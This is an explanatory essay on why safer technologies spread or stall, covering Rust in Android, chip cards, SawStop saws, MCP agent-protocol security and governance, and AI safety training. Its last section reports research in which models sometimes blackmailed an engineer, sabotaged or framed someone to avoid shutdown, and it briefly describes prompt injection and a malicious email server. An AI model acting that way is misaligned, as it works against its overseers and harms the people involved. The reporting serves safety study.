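Engineers wrote much of Android, Google's phone operating system, in the older languages C and C++. Programmers using those languages must make sure that a program never writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data or uses memory it has already released. Attackers can use such mistakes, called memory errors, to take over a phone. Rust is a newer, memory-safe language. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could cause a memory error, and further checks stop the program if one arises while it runs.

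Google could make Android safer without rewriting its old code in Rust, because old code gets safer as engineers find and fix its flaws. Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory errors. Each year engineers fix a fifth of them and new code adds 200, so the total stays at 1,000. If all new code is memory-safe instead, the total falls to about 330 in five years.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that these bugs made up less than 20% of Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google could convert Android to Rust one component at a time because Rust code can call C functions.

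The safer language also saved Google time, at least once engineers knew it. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's advantage in review time grew so much between 2023 and 2024 because engineers were becoming more expert in it.

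Google was measuring its own project, and nobody assigned the languages at random. Vander Stoep compared only Google engineers, many of whom use both languages, which removes some obvious differences between the groups. But teams may still have chosen Rust for the components that were easiest to get right.

Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Even if people had found only one in a hundred of its flaws, the Rust code would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate in C and C++. These numbers count flaws that attackers could have used, not attacks, so they measure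 harm only indirectly.

If Google had stayed with C++, phone owners and people whose messages or photos were on those phones would have borne most of the harm. Google would have borne some too, since it has to write the patches. Graydon Hoare started Rust as a personal project in 2006 while working for the browser maker Mozilla. Mozilla later paid a team to develop it, but cut many of its staff in 2020. A foundation supported by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others took over the following year. Rust is free to use, so Google needed nobody's permission, and Hoare had no product that Google could shut out.

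### Machine-checked proofs for existing code

Android still contains a great deal of C and C++. Engineers can make such code safer without replacing it by proving it is free of certain errors. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. This used to take far too much work for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the CompCert compiler took about three person-years, and seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

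AI is making it much cheaper to produce machine-checkable proofs of software's security properties. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from this library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could try only some of those inputs. The proof does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or uses of the library that the test programs don't include. A program without memory errors can also still give wrong answers. The seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, is stronger because it established that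 the system does what its specification requires.

Even limited proofs could help, because a flaw in an open-source library can harm users of every program built on it, and the volunteers who maintain these libraries can rarely afford verification. Verifying and patching one library makes it safer even if nobody verifies the others, so verification avoids the kind of bootstrapping problem that Ozment and Schechter described. A fall in cost should therefore lead fairly directly to more use. Maintainers will have to update the proofs whenever they change the code, and nobody yet knows how much that will cost over several years.

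### Encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can someone who breaks into its servers. The Signal protocol, which Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike developed at a small group called Open Whisper Systems, uses a new key for every message. Someone who steals one key can't use it to read earlier messages, and if the thief no longer has access to the phone, the conversation becomes private again after further exchanges.

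Their own app, Signal, has tens of millions of users. Most people who use the protocol got it from WhatsApp, which began adding it in 2014 and finished in April 2016, when WhatsApp had more than a billion users. It has since passed three billion. Facebook Messenger, Skype and Google's Messages app adopted the protocol too, though Messenger introduced it as an option in 2016 and made it the default only in December 2023.

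As with railway couplers, encryption works only if both sides have it. WhatsApp controlled the software at both ends, so it could protect nearly all conversations with an update that users only had to install.

WhatsApp gave up little by adopting the protocol. It did not sell advertising based on what people wrote, so it lost no income when it could no longer read their messages. It gained a selling point and had less to lose if someone broke into its servers. It could also still see who contacted whom and when. Messenger had more to give up, because it kept people's message history on its servers so that they could read it from any device. Its adoption was long delayed partly because it had to rebuild the features that relied on this storage.

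Without encryption, the harm would have fallen on users and the people they wrote to. But police forces and child-protection groups argue that encryption also hides abuse from the companies that used to detect and report it, and the victims of that abuse are often not users. So whether an encrypted messenger is technically safer depends on how one weighs these harms. User numbers can't settle this, and nobody has a reliable count of the interceptions that encryption prevented.

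The protocol's inventors did not get rich from it, but they kept their app. Brian Acton, a founder of WhatsApp, left its parent company in 2017 and gave $50 million the next year to start the non-profit Signal Foundation. Signal therefore still competes with the company that spread its protocol.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to let other messaging services connect to them if those services ask. The requirement first covered messages between two people, was extended to group chats in September 2025, and will extend to voice and video calls in September 2027. The connection must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, that WhatsApp and Messenger give their own users. Meta, which owns both, asks other services to use the Signal protocol or show that their own protocol is equally secure. In November 2025, Meta announced WhatsApp's first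 two connections in Europe, with the small apps BirdyChat and Haiku.

Such a connection is a gateway, and it weakens the advantage WhatsApp gets from its size. It also carries a risk, because encryption can't control what the other app does with a message after decrypting it. Signal has declined to connect because it collects less information about its users than WhatsApp does and doesn't want to lower that standard. The Signal protocol may not remain the common choice. Vander Stoep reports that Google is preparing to use MLS, a newer protocol, for secure messages between phones, and has written its implementation in Rust.

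### Chip payment cards

The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a different code for each purchase, which makes a copied code useless. Europe had largely switched to chips by the mid-2000s, but most American shops still read only stripes ten years later.

Visa and Mastercard write the rules that banks and shops must accept to join their networks, though they issue few cards and run no shops themselves. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss if someone used a counterfeit of it in an American shop, so a shop gained almost nothing by buying a chip reader. From 1 October 2015, the networks put the loss on whichever side had the older equipment. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the stripe, the shop had to pay, through its own bank. If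 both had chip equipment, the issuing bank still paid. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, had until April 2021 after two postponements.

Chip readers spread quickly after the change. Visa counted about 392,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by the end of 2018. At shops that had converted, losses from counterfeit cards were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

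As more shops installed chip readers, the remaining shops also had more reason to install them, which helped bring in the late adopters. Suppose thieves use copied cards to steal $1 million a year, spread evenly over 1,000 shops, so each shop loses $1,000. If 900 shops install chip readers and the thieves steal the same total from the other 100, each of those loses $10,000.

But thieves could also move online, where a shop asks for the number on the card and never reads the chip. The Federal Reserve's estimates for the first year show fraud falling in shops and rising elsewhere:

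| Type of card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud. Total fraud rose even though the new equipment worked as intended. Most American banks also chose not to require a PIN with the chip, so a thief could still use a stolen card in a shop.

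The networks gained more trust in their cards without buying the equipment. Banks paid for new cards but had less counterfeit fraud to cover, while shops paid for new terminals and took on new losses. Some shops sued in 2016, saying they had bought chip readers but were still paying for fraud because the networks had not yet certified the equipment. The networks could impose these costs because few shops can afford to stop taking cards.

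Roland Moreno, a French inventor, patented an early chip card in 1974 and earned a good deal from licences. His original patents expired long before American shops switched to chip cards, so they don't explain the delay. Cards still carry a magnetic stripe because some shops have no chip reader, and thieves can still copy it. Mastercard plans to stop putting the stripe on new credit and debit cards by 2029.

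### Table saws

A table saw's circular blade sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes wood towards it. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented a brake called SawStop. It puts an electrical signal on the blade, and when skin contact changes that signal, the brake stops the blade, which drops below the table. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes tests in which a probe moving at one metre per second took the place of a finger. The blade cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe. Cuts less than about 4 millimetres deep generally heal without complications.

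Gass began offering the brake to the large manufacturers in 2000, and none of them adopted it. In a 2010 radio report published by LAist, he recalled them telling him that "safety doesn't sell". The reporter Chris Arnold wrote in 2004 that the companies also considered the brake unproven and expected retooling their factories to cost tens of millions of dollars.

Ryobi came close to signing a licence in 2002, according to Hackaday (2017). It would have paid 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8% if the rest of the industry adopted the brake. But Stanley Black & Decker told the commission that Gass's company, SawStop, had refused licences to several firms, including Ryobi and Bosch, according to the trade blog ToolGuyd. These accounts may concern different years, since SawStop had less reason to license the brake to competitors once it was selling saws itself.

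Gass started making saws in Taiwan and by 2010 claimed to have the best-selling cabinet saw in America. Cabinet saws are the large, expensive kind that professionals keep in a workshop. He had shown that safety does sell, at least to people already spending thousands of dollars. But most buyers want a small bench saw, and the brake adds much more to its price in proportion. The commission's estimates show the difference:

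| Type of saw | Share of sales | Typical prices | Cost of injuries over the life of one saw | Cost of adding the brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 79% | $139 to $1,399 | $3,503 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor | 12% | $599 to $1,999 | $5,750 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet | 9% | $1,399 to $4,999 | $12,865 | $576 to $1,276 |

The last column includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. It leaves out royalties, but these don't look decisive, because even the higher rate offered to Ryobi would come to $32 on a saw with a wholesale price of $400.

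By these estimates the brake is worth its cost on every type of saw, and most of the harm falls on the person using it. Yet few buyers of bench saws pay for one, for several reasons. The commission's figures imply that a bench saw has about a 5% chance of injuring someone badly enough to need treatment over a ten-year life, and a careful woodworker may expect a lower risk. Over two-thirds of the estimated injury cost is pain and lost quality of life, which is easy to ignore when buying a saw. Some buyers also never use the saw themselves. Carlos Osorio, who installed floors, badly injured his hand in 2005 on a $179 Ryobi saw that his employer had bought.

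### Liability and patents

Osorio sued Ryobi, claiming that its saw was defectively designed, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million. The appeal court upheld the award. Judge Torruella (2011), in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, wrote that the jury could weigh the extra cost and weight of a safety brake against the danger, and that Osorio could win even if no competitor already sold a saw with one.

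Fear of such lawsuits may have slowed adoption. Osorio alleged that manufacturers had a collective understanding that if one of them adopted the brake, the others would face more liability for leaving it out. In 2004, Arnold's industry sources worried that a company that fitted the brake to some models could be sued over the rest. The card networks' rule had no such drawback, and a shop that installed a chip reader escaped liability for counterfeit cards used at that reader.

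SawStop sued the manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed to boycott its technology and manipulated the industry's safety standards. An appeal court dismissed the claim about standards but let the boycott claim go ahead (Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015)). SawStop later lost because it had sued too late (Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018)), so the courts never decided whether there had been a boycott. In 2015 and 2016 the standards organisation UL held votes on adding a blade-contact requirement to its voluntary standard, and both failed.

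Patents then kept a competing safe saw off the American market. Bosch had developed a saw that pulled the blade down without destroying it. In the Consumer Product Safety Commission's tests, it limited cuts about as well as SawStop's. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found in January 2017 that Bosch had infringed two patents and barred it from importing or selling the saw. The safety commission's *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* (2023) recounts that TTS, a German toolmaker, acquired SawStop from Gass and his partners in 2017. Gass had built a successful business, and its new owner had become an incumbent in safe saws.

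### The abandoned federal rule

Gass and his partners asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory standard in 2003. The version the commission proposed 20 years later would have limited the cut in a test like the one above to 3.5 millimetres and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. The commission estimated that table saw blades caused about 49,000 injuries a year that needed medical treatment. About 9% were amputations, which accounted for more than half of the total cost of the injuries.

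It put the rule's net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The commission assumed that brakes would prevent 90% of injury costs, but these totals treat all of those costs as prevented. Using the 90% figure lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still a large gain.

A more serious doubt concerns the improved blade guards that the industry's voluntary standard has required since 2010. A commission study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times as high on saws that didn't meet this standard. If that is right, newer saws were already much safer, and the commission conceded that the rule's benefits might then fall slightly short of its costs. But emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021, although saws with the new guards had become common by then. People often take the guards off to see the blade or make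 certain cuts. The commission gave more weight to the injury trend than to the single-year study.

The more politically influential objection was that a safety rule would hand the market to one company. SawStop's jobsite saw cost $1,300 to $1,600, compared with $400 to $650 for other professional bench saws, according to *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* by the Power Tool Institute, which represents the manufacturers. In February 2024 SawStop promised to open an important patent to the public once a rule took effect (Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule for Table Saws* (2024)). That May it sued Felder, another maker of safe saws, over three other patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and concluded that it still meant to act as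 a gatekeeper. Gass told Arnold (2024) that his motives didn't matter if the rule left society better off. But the cost to buyers depended partly on what SawStop would charge competitors to use its patents.

Carrier Management (2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties had also objected to requiring a technology that one manufacturer owned. In August 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, with Feldman now its acting chairman, announced that it would drop the rule. Its *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated Fail to Advance Safety* quotes his objection to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or favour foreign competitors. The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025, and the Federal Register notice (2025) states that any future action would need a new proposal.

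SawStop's promise to free its patent depended on the rule, so competitors can't count on it. But they may not have to wait for a regulator. Two of SawStop's patents had expired by 2023, and ENR reports that other companies have since released saws with their own ways of reducing injuries.

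## Protocols for AI agents

Engineers spent decades adding security to internet protocols that were already in wide use. Protocols for AI agents are spreading much faster. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) about 15 months after its release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

### Calling a tool and handing over a task

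An AI model needs other software to look something up or change anything outside the conversation. Without a common protocol, developers may have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool, so 10 agents and 50 tools could need 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they need only one for each agent and one for each tool, or 60 in total.

MCP is a shared protocol of this kind. A program called an MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. The application that runs the model, called the host, passes these descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. The server may run on the user's own computer or elsewhere on the internet.

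Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can send it a task, follow the task's progress and receive the result without seeing how it works inside.

Suppose a company asks its agent to arrange a staff meeting in Lisbon. The agent uses MCP to call a calendar tool with the names of the 20 people attending, and the tool returns two days in May when everyone is free. The agent then reads the agent card of a travel company's agent and uses A2A to ask it to book 20 rooms for those days. The travel company's agent may work for an hour, ask about the budget and send a confirmation. It may itself use MCP to search hotel booking systems.

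### Where the protocols compete

MCP and A2A are mostly complements. An agent with more tools is more useful to other agents, and one that can delegate needs fewer tools of its own. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, describe the protocols as layers of one system rather than competitors. Most of them work at Microsoft, which helps govern both protocols, but Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* draws the same distinction.

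Competition is stronger between protocols that do the same job. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before A2A, and both let agents exchange messages and work together. IBM's protocol merged into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The merger came before many users could become dependent on the losing design.

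*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares two further proposals. The Agent Network Protocol routes messages between agents without a central directory. ERC-8004 is a draft scheme for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. Both overlap with A2A in how agents find and identify one another. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards that let an agent prove its identity.

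MCP and A2A also overlap a little. An extension to MCP lets a server start a long task and report on it later, so the travel company could offer its agent as an MCP tool instead of using A2A. MCP also competes with using no protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic recently advised using MCP mainly for remote services, because agents can often do local work with command-line programs or built-in skills.

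### Why MCP became the standard

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, one of its main competitors, began supporting it in March 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250.

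Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the kits for building MCP software get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. This overstates the number of users, since automated systems can download the same kit many times, but it suggests that use is growing very fast.

MCP did not win on safety. Its first version did not require remote servers to check who was calling them. The specification first covered such checks in its 26 March 2025 version, the same month OpenAI adopted MCP, so OpenAI can't have chosen it for a record of secure remote use. But MCP didn't beat a safer rival either, since it mostly replaced connections that developers had written themselves, and those may have been no more secure.

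Openness probably helped MCP, since OpenAI would have had reason to avoid a protocol that a competitor could close or charge for. But IBM's protocol was open too, and it no longer exists separately. The foundation's neutrality can't explain MCP's early success, because the foundation did not exist until nine months after OpenAI adopted MCP.

Timing and rivals' support fit the history better. MCP appeared four months before IBM's protocol and five months before A2A, neither of which was mainly for connecting agents to tools. Once OpenAI supported MCP, a company could build one server and reach users of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Each new server made MCP more useful to other hosts, which is an indirect network effect. OpenAI was also one of the few companies large enough to promote an alternative. RCA's choice of VHS similarly influenced other American brands.

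It's hard to separate these two causes, because OpenAI might have promoted its own protocol if MCP had arrived a year later.

### What the security measurements count

Three studies published in 2026 measured the security of MCP servers. Many remote servers use OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. Others use a fixed key, and some require no authentication.

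Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected devices. Of these, 3,233 offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 used a fixed key and 2,428 used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched 11 sources, confirmed 640 servers and ran security tests on 414 of them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) started from all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry and scanned the 14,353 whose source code was available.

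| Study | What it measured | Number of servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers with no authentication | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers without OAuth | 7,973 | 69.55% |
| Padilla | Live servers with no authentication, in one scan | 464 | 22.8% |
| Padilla | Tested servers without OAuth | 414 | 91.8% |
| Kraishan | Source code with an apparent high-severity weakness | 14,353 | 11.14% |
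| Kraishan | The same, corrected for false alarms | 14,353 | About 7.6% |

The two most quoted figures, 40.55% and 91.8%, measure different things. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so Padilla's 91.8% should be compared with the 69.55% from Zhou and colleagues.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose servers. The scan confirmed a server only if it replied to a greeting without demanding credentials, and the tests left out other servers that refused access. Servers with OAuth are the most likely to refuse. Suppose 700 of 1,000 servers lack OAuth and the scan misses four-fifths of the 300 that have it. The tests would then cover 700 servers without OAuth and 60 with it, so 92% of the tested servers would lack it.

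Kraishan's figure is much lower partly because it comes from source code. A server can have sound code and still be open to everyone because its operator set it up badly. The registry also includes many servers that people run only on their own computers, where a remote attacker can't normally reach them.

Kraishan checked 42 of the scanner's findings by hand for each of seven kinds of weakness. For code that would accept outside connections without authentication, 30 of the 42 findings were right, which lowers the share of affected servers from 9.57% to about 6.8%. For another kind, only seven were right. Kraishan also checked 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two. The corrected figures exclude false alarms but don't add missed problems, so the true share could be somewhat above 7.6%.

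### How much harm the weaknesses could do

None of these figures measures harm. In a random sample of the open servers, Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server gave access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Those customers had no say in how the company set up its server, so any harm to them would be external.

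Many servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla found in one scan, 193 were gone three days later. But across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's computer. An attacker could use such a tool to do serious damage in a few minutes.

Attacks have already happened. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for sending email that worked properly for 15 versions. It then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address, which also exposed the people who wrote to those users.

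A user who checks a server before installing it may learn little about what it will do later. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination without changing their identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's name stayed the same while its traffic went to a different host. Most of these changes were probably routine moves, but users cannot tell a move from a takeover using the registry.

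Kraishan's scanner checked 14,353 servers and found no clear case of one hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack that security researchers have written a great deal about. The scanner could miss disguised cases. The common problems were more ordinary, such as missing authentication.

Popular servers were not much safer. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and the number of weaknesses in its code. In the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had an apparent high-severity weakness, compared with 11.1% overall. After adjusting for the amount and age of the code, more popular servers did have fewer weaknesses, but popularity explained little of the variation. An imperfect scanner would hide part of any real relationship. Even so, users who copy other users' choices get little protection.

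Padilla attributes much of the problem to defaults. Anthropic designed MCP mainly for servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system keeps strangers out. Developers can now put the same kind of server on the internet with a few commands, and authentication is off by default. As with DNSSEC, many people seem to keep the default.

### Authorisation as a later option

Bucknall and colleagues base their warning that MCP could become harder to secure on three episodes.

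Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added authorisation in March 2025, but only as an option for operators who wanted to restrict access. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) specification still calls it optional. This makes sense for a server that publishes weather forecasts, but a server that holds customer records can also omit it.

MCP at first relied on dynamic client registration to identify hosts to servers. This method lets any program register automatically, which suited MCP because a server may have to deal with many hosts that have never connected to it before. But operators have to add careful checks, and many didn't. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used the method and found related flaws in 115.

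That result may not apply to other servers. The 119 came from 2,428 servers with OAuth, and the researchers had to exclude 316 that they couldn't access because of strict company controls. Those 316 may well have been among the safest.

In November 2025, MCP's maintainers began to prefer a different registration method but kept the old one so that existing software would still work. They formally deprecated the old method in July 2026, meaning they advise against it and plan to remove it. The project's release notes require at least twelve months between deprecation and removal (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the old method will probably remain until at least July 2027, 20 months after the maintainers began to prefer the other one.

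### A fix that would have broken existing servers

The third episode began in April 2026, when the company OX Security reported a weakness in how hosts start MCP servers on a user's computer. The official development kits pass the start command from the host's settings to the operating system without checking it, so someone who could change those settings could make the host run a different program.

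One proposed fix was for hosts to start only verified servers with a published description of what to run. Every existing local server would have stopped starting until its developer published one, and makers of hosts would have had to enforce the rule.

Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol treats the host's settings as trustworthy, so Anthropic considers the developer of the host application responsible for protecting them. OX Security objected that this puts "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer" (quoted in SecurityWeek). It also suggested a milder change that would require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode to keep the old behaviour.

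Anthropic has a point, because a host's developer knows where its settings come from, information the protocol lacks. Someone who can already change settings on a computer may have other ways to cause harm. But a safeguard in the shared kits would protect every host built with them, including those whose developers know little about security. Similarly, the AI provider in Tsoy's model can do safety work once for all its customers.

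### Whether MCP is already too hard to change

Bucknall and colleagues show that the conditions for a security deficit exist, but say they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP". The three measurement studies found many weak servers, but they don't show that the protocol caused the weaknesses or that fixing them would be harder now than in 2025.

If a fix takes each server's developer one day, it takes 1,000 days of work for 1,000 servers and 70,000 days for 70,000 servers. It also protects 70 times as many servers, so the larger number does not by itself make the fix less worthwhile. The difficulty is getting so many developers to act, especially when hosts can't insist on the new method until most servers have it.

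MCP's maintainers have since shown that they can make a large, incompatible change. The July 2026 version ended the sessions that had tied each host to one copy of a server. Any copy can now answer any request, which makes it much easier to run a service for millions of people. The project said in May that this change "needed a clean break" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It gave developers ten weeks to test the new version, and four official development kits supported it on the day of release.

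The same release included several security improvements. For example, hosts must now check which authorisation service answered them, so an attacker cannot pass off one service's reply as another's. Developers who upgrade for easier scaling also get these improvements, much as British households got safer plugs with a cheaper wiring system.

This is some evidence against Bucknall and colleagues' view that agent protocols could face difficulties at least as great as the internet's. But publishing a new version is much easier than getting everyone to use it, as IPv6 showed.

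According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy for removing features before July, and breaking changes could come without warning. The new rules give developers a year to prepare, which may make them more willing to accept a safer replacement, but attackers can also use that year to exploit the old feature.

A safer protocol would still leave some attacks possible. Bucknall and colleagues point out that many of them work because models follow malicious instructions, so defending against them calls for safer models and agents as well as better authentication.

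### Who controls the foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its charter allows at most eight top-tier members, and the same eight have held those places since the start: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each of the eight top-tier members appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. Of the more than 240 other members, those in the second tier share a single seat and the rest have none. The eight also appoint everyone on the technical committee.

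Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the foundation's first projects, so for the first three years they can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the number of top-tier members. Bucknall and colleagues found neither this veto nor the limit on top-tier members in two similar Linux Foundation bodies.

Two lead maintainers, not the board, have the final say over the MCP specification, and they hold the position for life. Six core maintainers work under them. Every maintainer is an employee of one of the eight top-tier companies, and other contributors cannot remove them. By contrast, a randomly chosen committee of active participants appoints many of the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols. Company influence is also a problem there, since large firms pay many of the participants.

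### Whether eight large members make a safer revision easier

Having so few people in charge should make it easier to agree on a safer revision. The eight companies also make or run many of the hosts and cloud services that use MCP, so they can adopt a change quickly. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security for this reason.

The July revision shows this speed. Google says it led the push to remove sessions because its teams needed MCP to handle millions of requests at once on its cloud service. It worked with other companies on the change, and Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare backed the release. Developers of small servers had to update their software, although most of them have no vote. The card networks were able to move American shops to chip cards for a similar reason.

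But this case shows only that the large members can make a disruptive change that they want. The fix proposed in April would also have been disruptive, and it would mainly have protected people whose hosts had weak safeguards. Anthropic rejected it, but the contrast between the two proposals is weak evidence about motives because Anthropic did not accept that the April fix addressed a flaw in MCP. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused their authority.

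A serious attack through MCP could frighten business customers away from agents, which would hurt all eight large members. They have less reason to act when the harm would fall on the customers of a small firm with an open server. Those customers have no seat on the board and may not know that MCP exists. Concentrated control therefore probably makes a safer revision easier when the eight companies expect to gain from it, and harder when they would bear the burden of protecting others.

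Some improvements don't need a new specification. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools for checking servers, and development kits that warn users when an agent connects to an unverified one. These warnings would resemble the browser warnings that helped HTTPS spread, and a few large host makers could show them to many users. But the MCP studies count servers rather than the calls agents make to them, so they can't show how often the warnings would interrupt people.

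## Safer designs in AI models and agents

Whether an AI model obeys a malicious instruction it reads in an email depends on how developers train the model and how they build the agent around it. Nearly all developers have adopted some safer designs, such as training on human preferences, but other safer designs have seen little use outside research papers.

### What the alignment tax includes

AI researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses and the extra computing it needs when it is made safer. The cleanest way to measure it is to take two copies of one model, add a safety measure to only one, and compare how many tasks they complete and how much computing they use. Comparing two companies' models doesn't measure it, because those models differ in many other ways.

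Developers pay some of the tax once, during training, and some every time the model does a task. A safety measure that adds $1 million to the cost of training would add a tenth of a cent per task if the model did a billion tasks. A safeguard that makes the model process 65,000 more tokens (words or parts of words) per task would add 6.5 cents per task, at $1 per million tokens. The developer of a popular model can therefore afford expensive safety training more easily than a safeguard that runs during every task.

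| Design | Safety cost | Who benefits | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Small, mostly during training | Mainly users | Standard |
| Training on ethical reasoning | Apparently small, during training | Users and people an agent might harm | Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5 |
| CaMeL | Fewer completed tasks and more computing | Users and people whose data the agent handles | Google uses a looser version in Chrome |
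| Readable reasoning | Possibly some speed and ability | Developers and the public | Common, but possibly in decline |

### Preference training

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only predicted how a text would continue. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the first model to give answers that the second scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

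People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Its training had mostly taught it to do what the user wanted, which protects other people only if the user means well.

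InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new data. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Customers had good reason to want InstructGPT even if they didn't care about safety. OpenAI made it the default for its customers in January 2022 and used the same method for ChatGPT that November.

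### Alignment training that carries over

Preference training worked less well once models became agents. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of email accounts in fictional companies and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had used ordinary conversations without tools.

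The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
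| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

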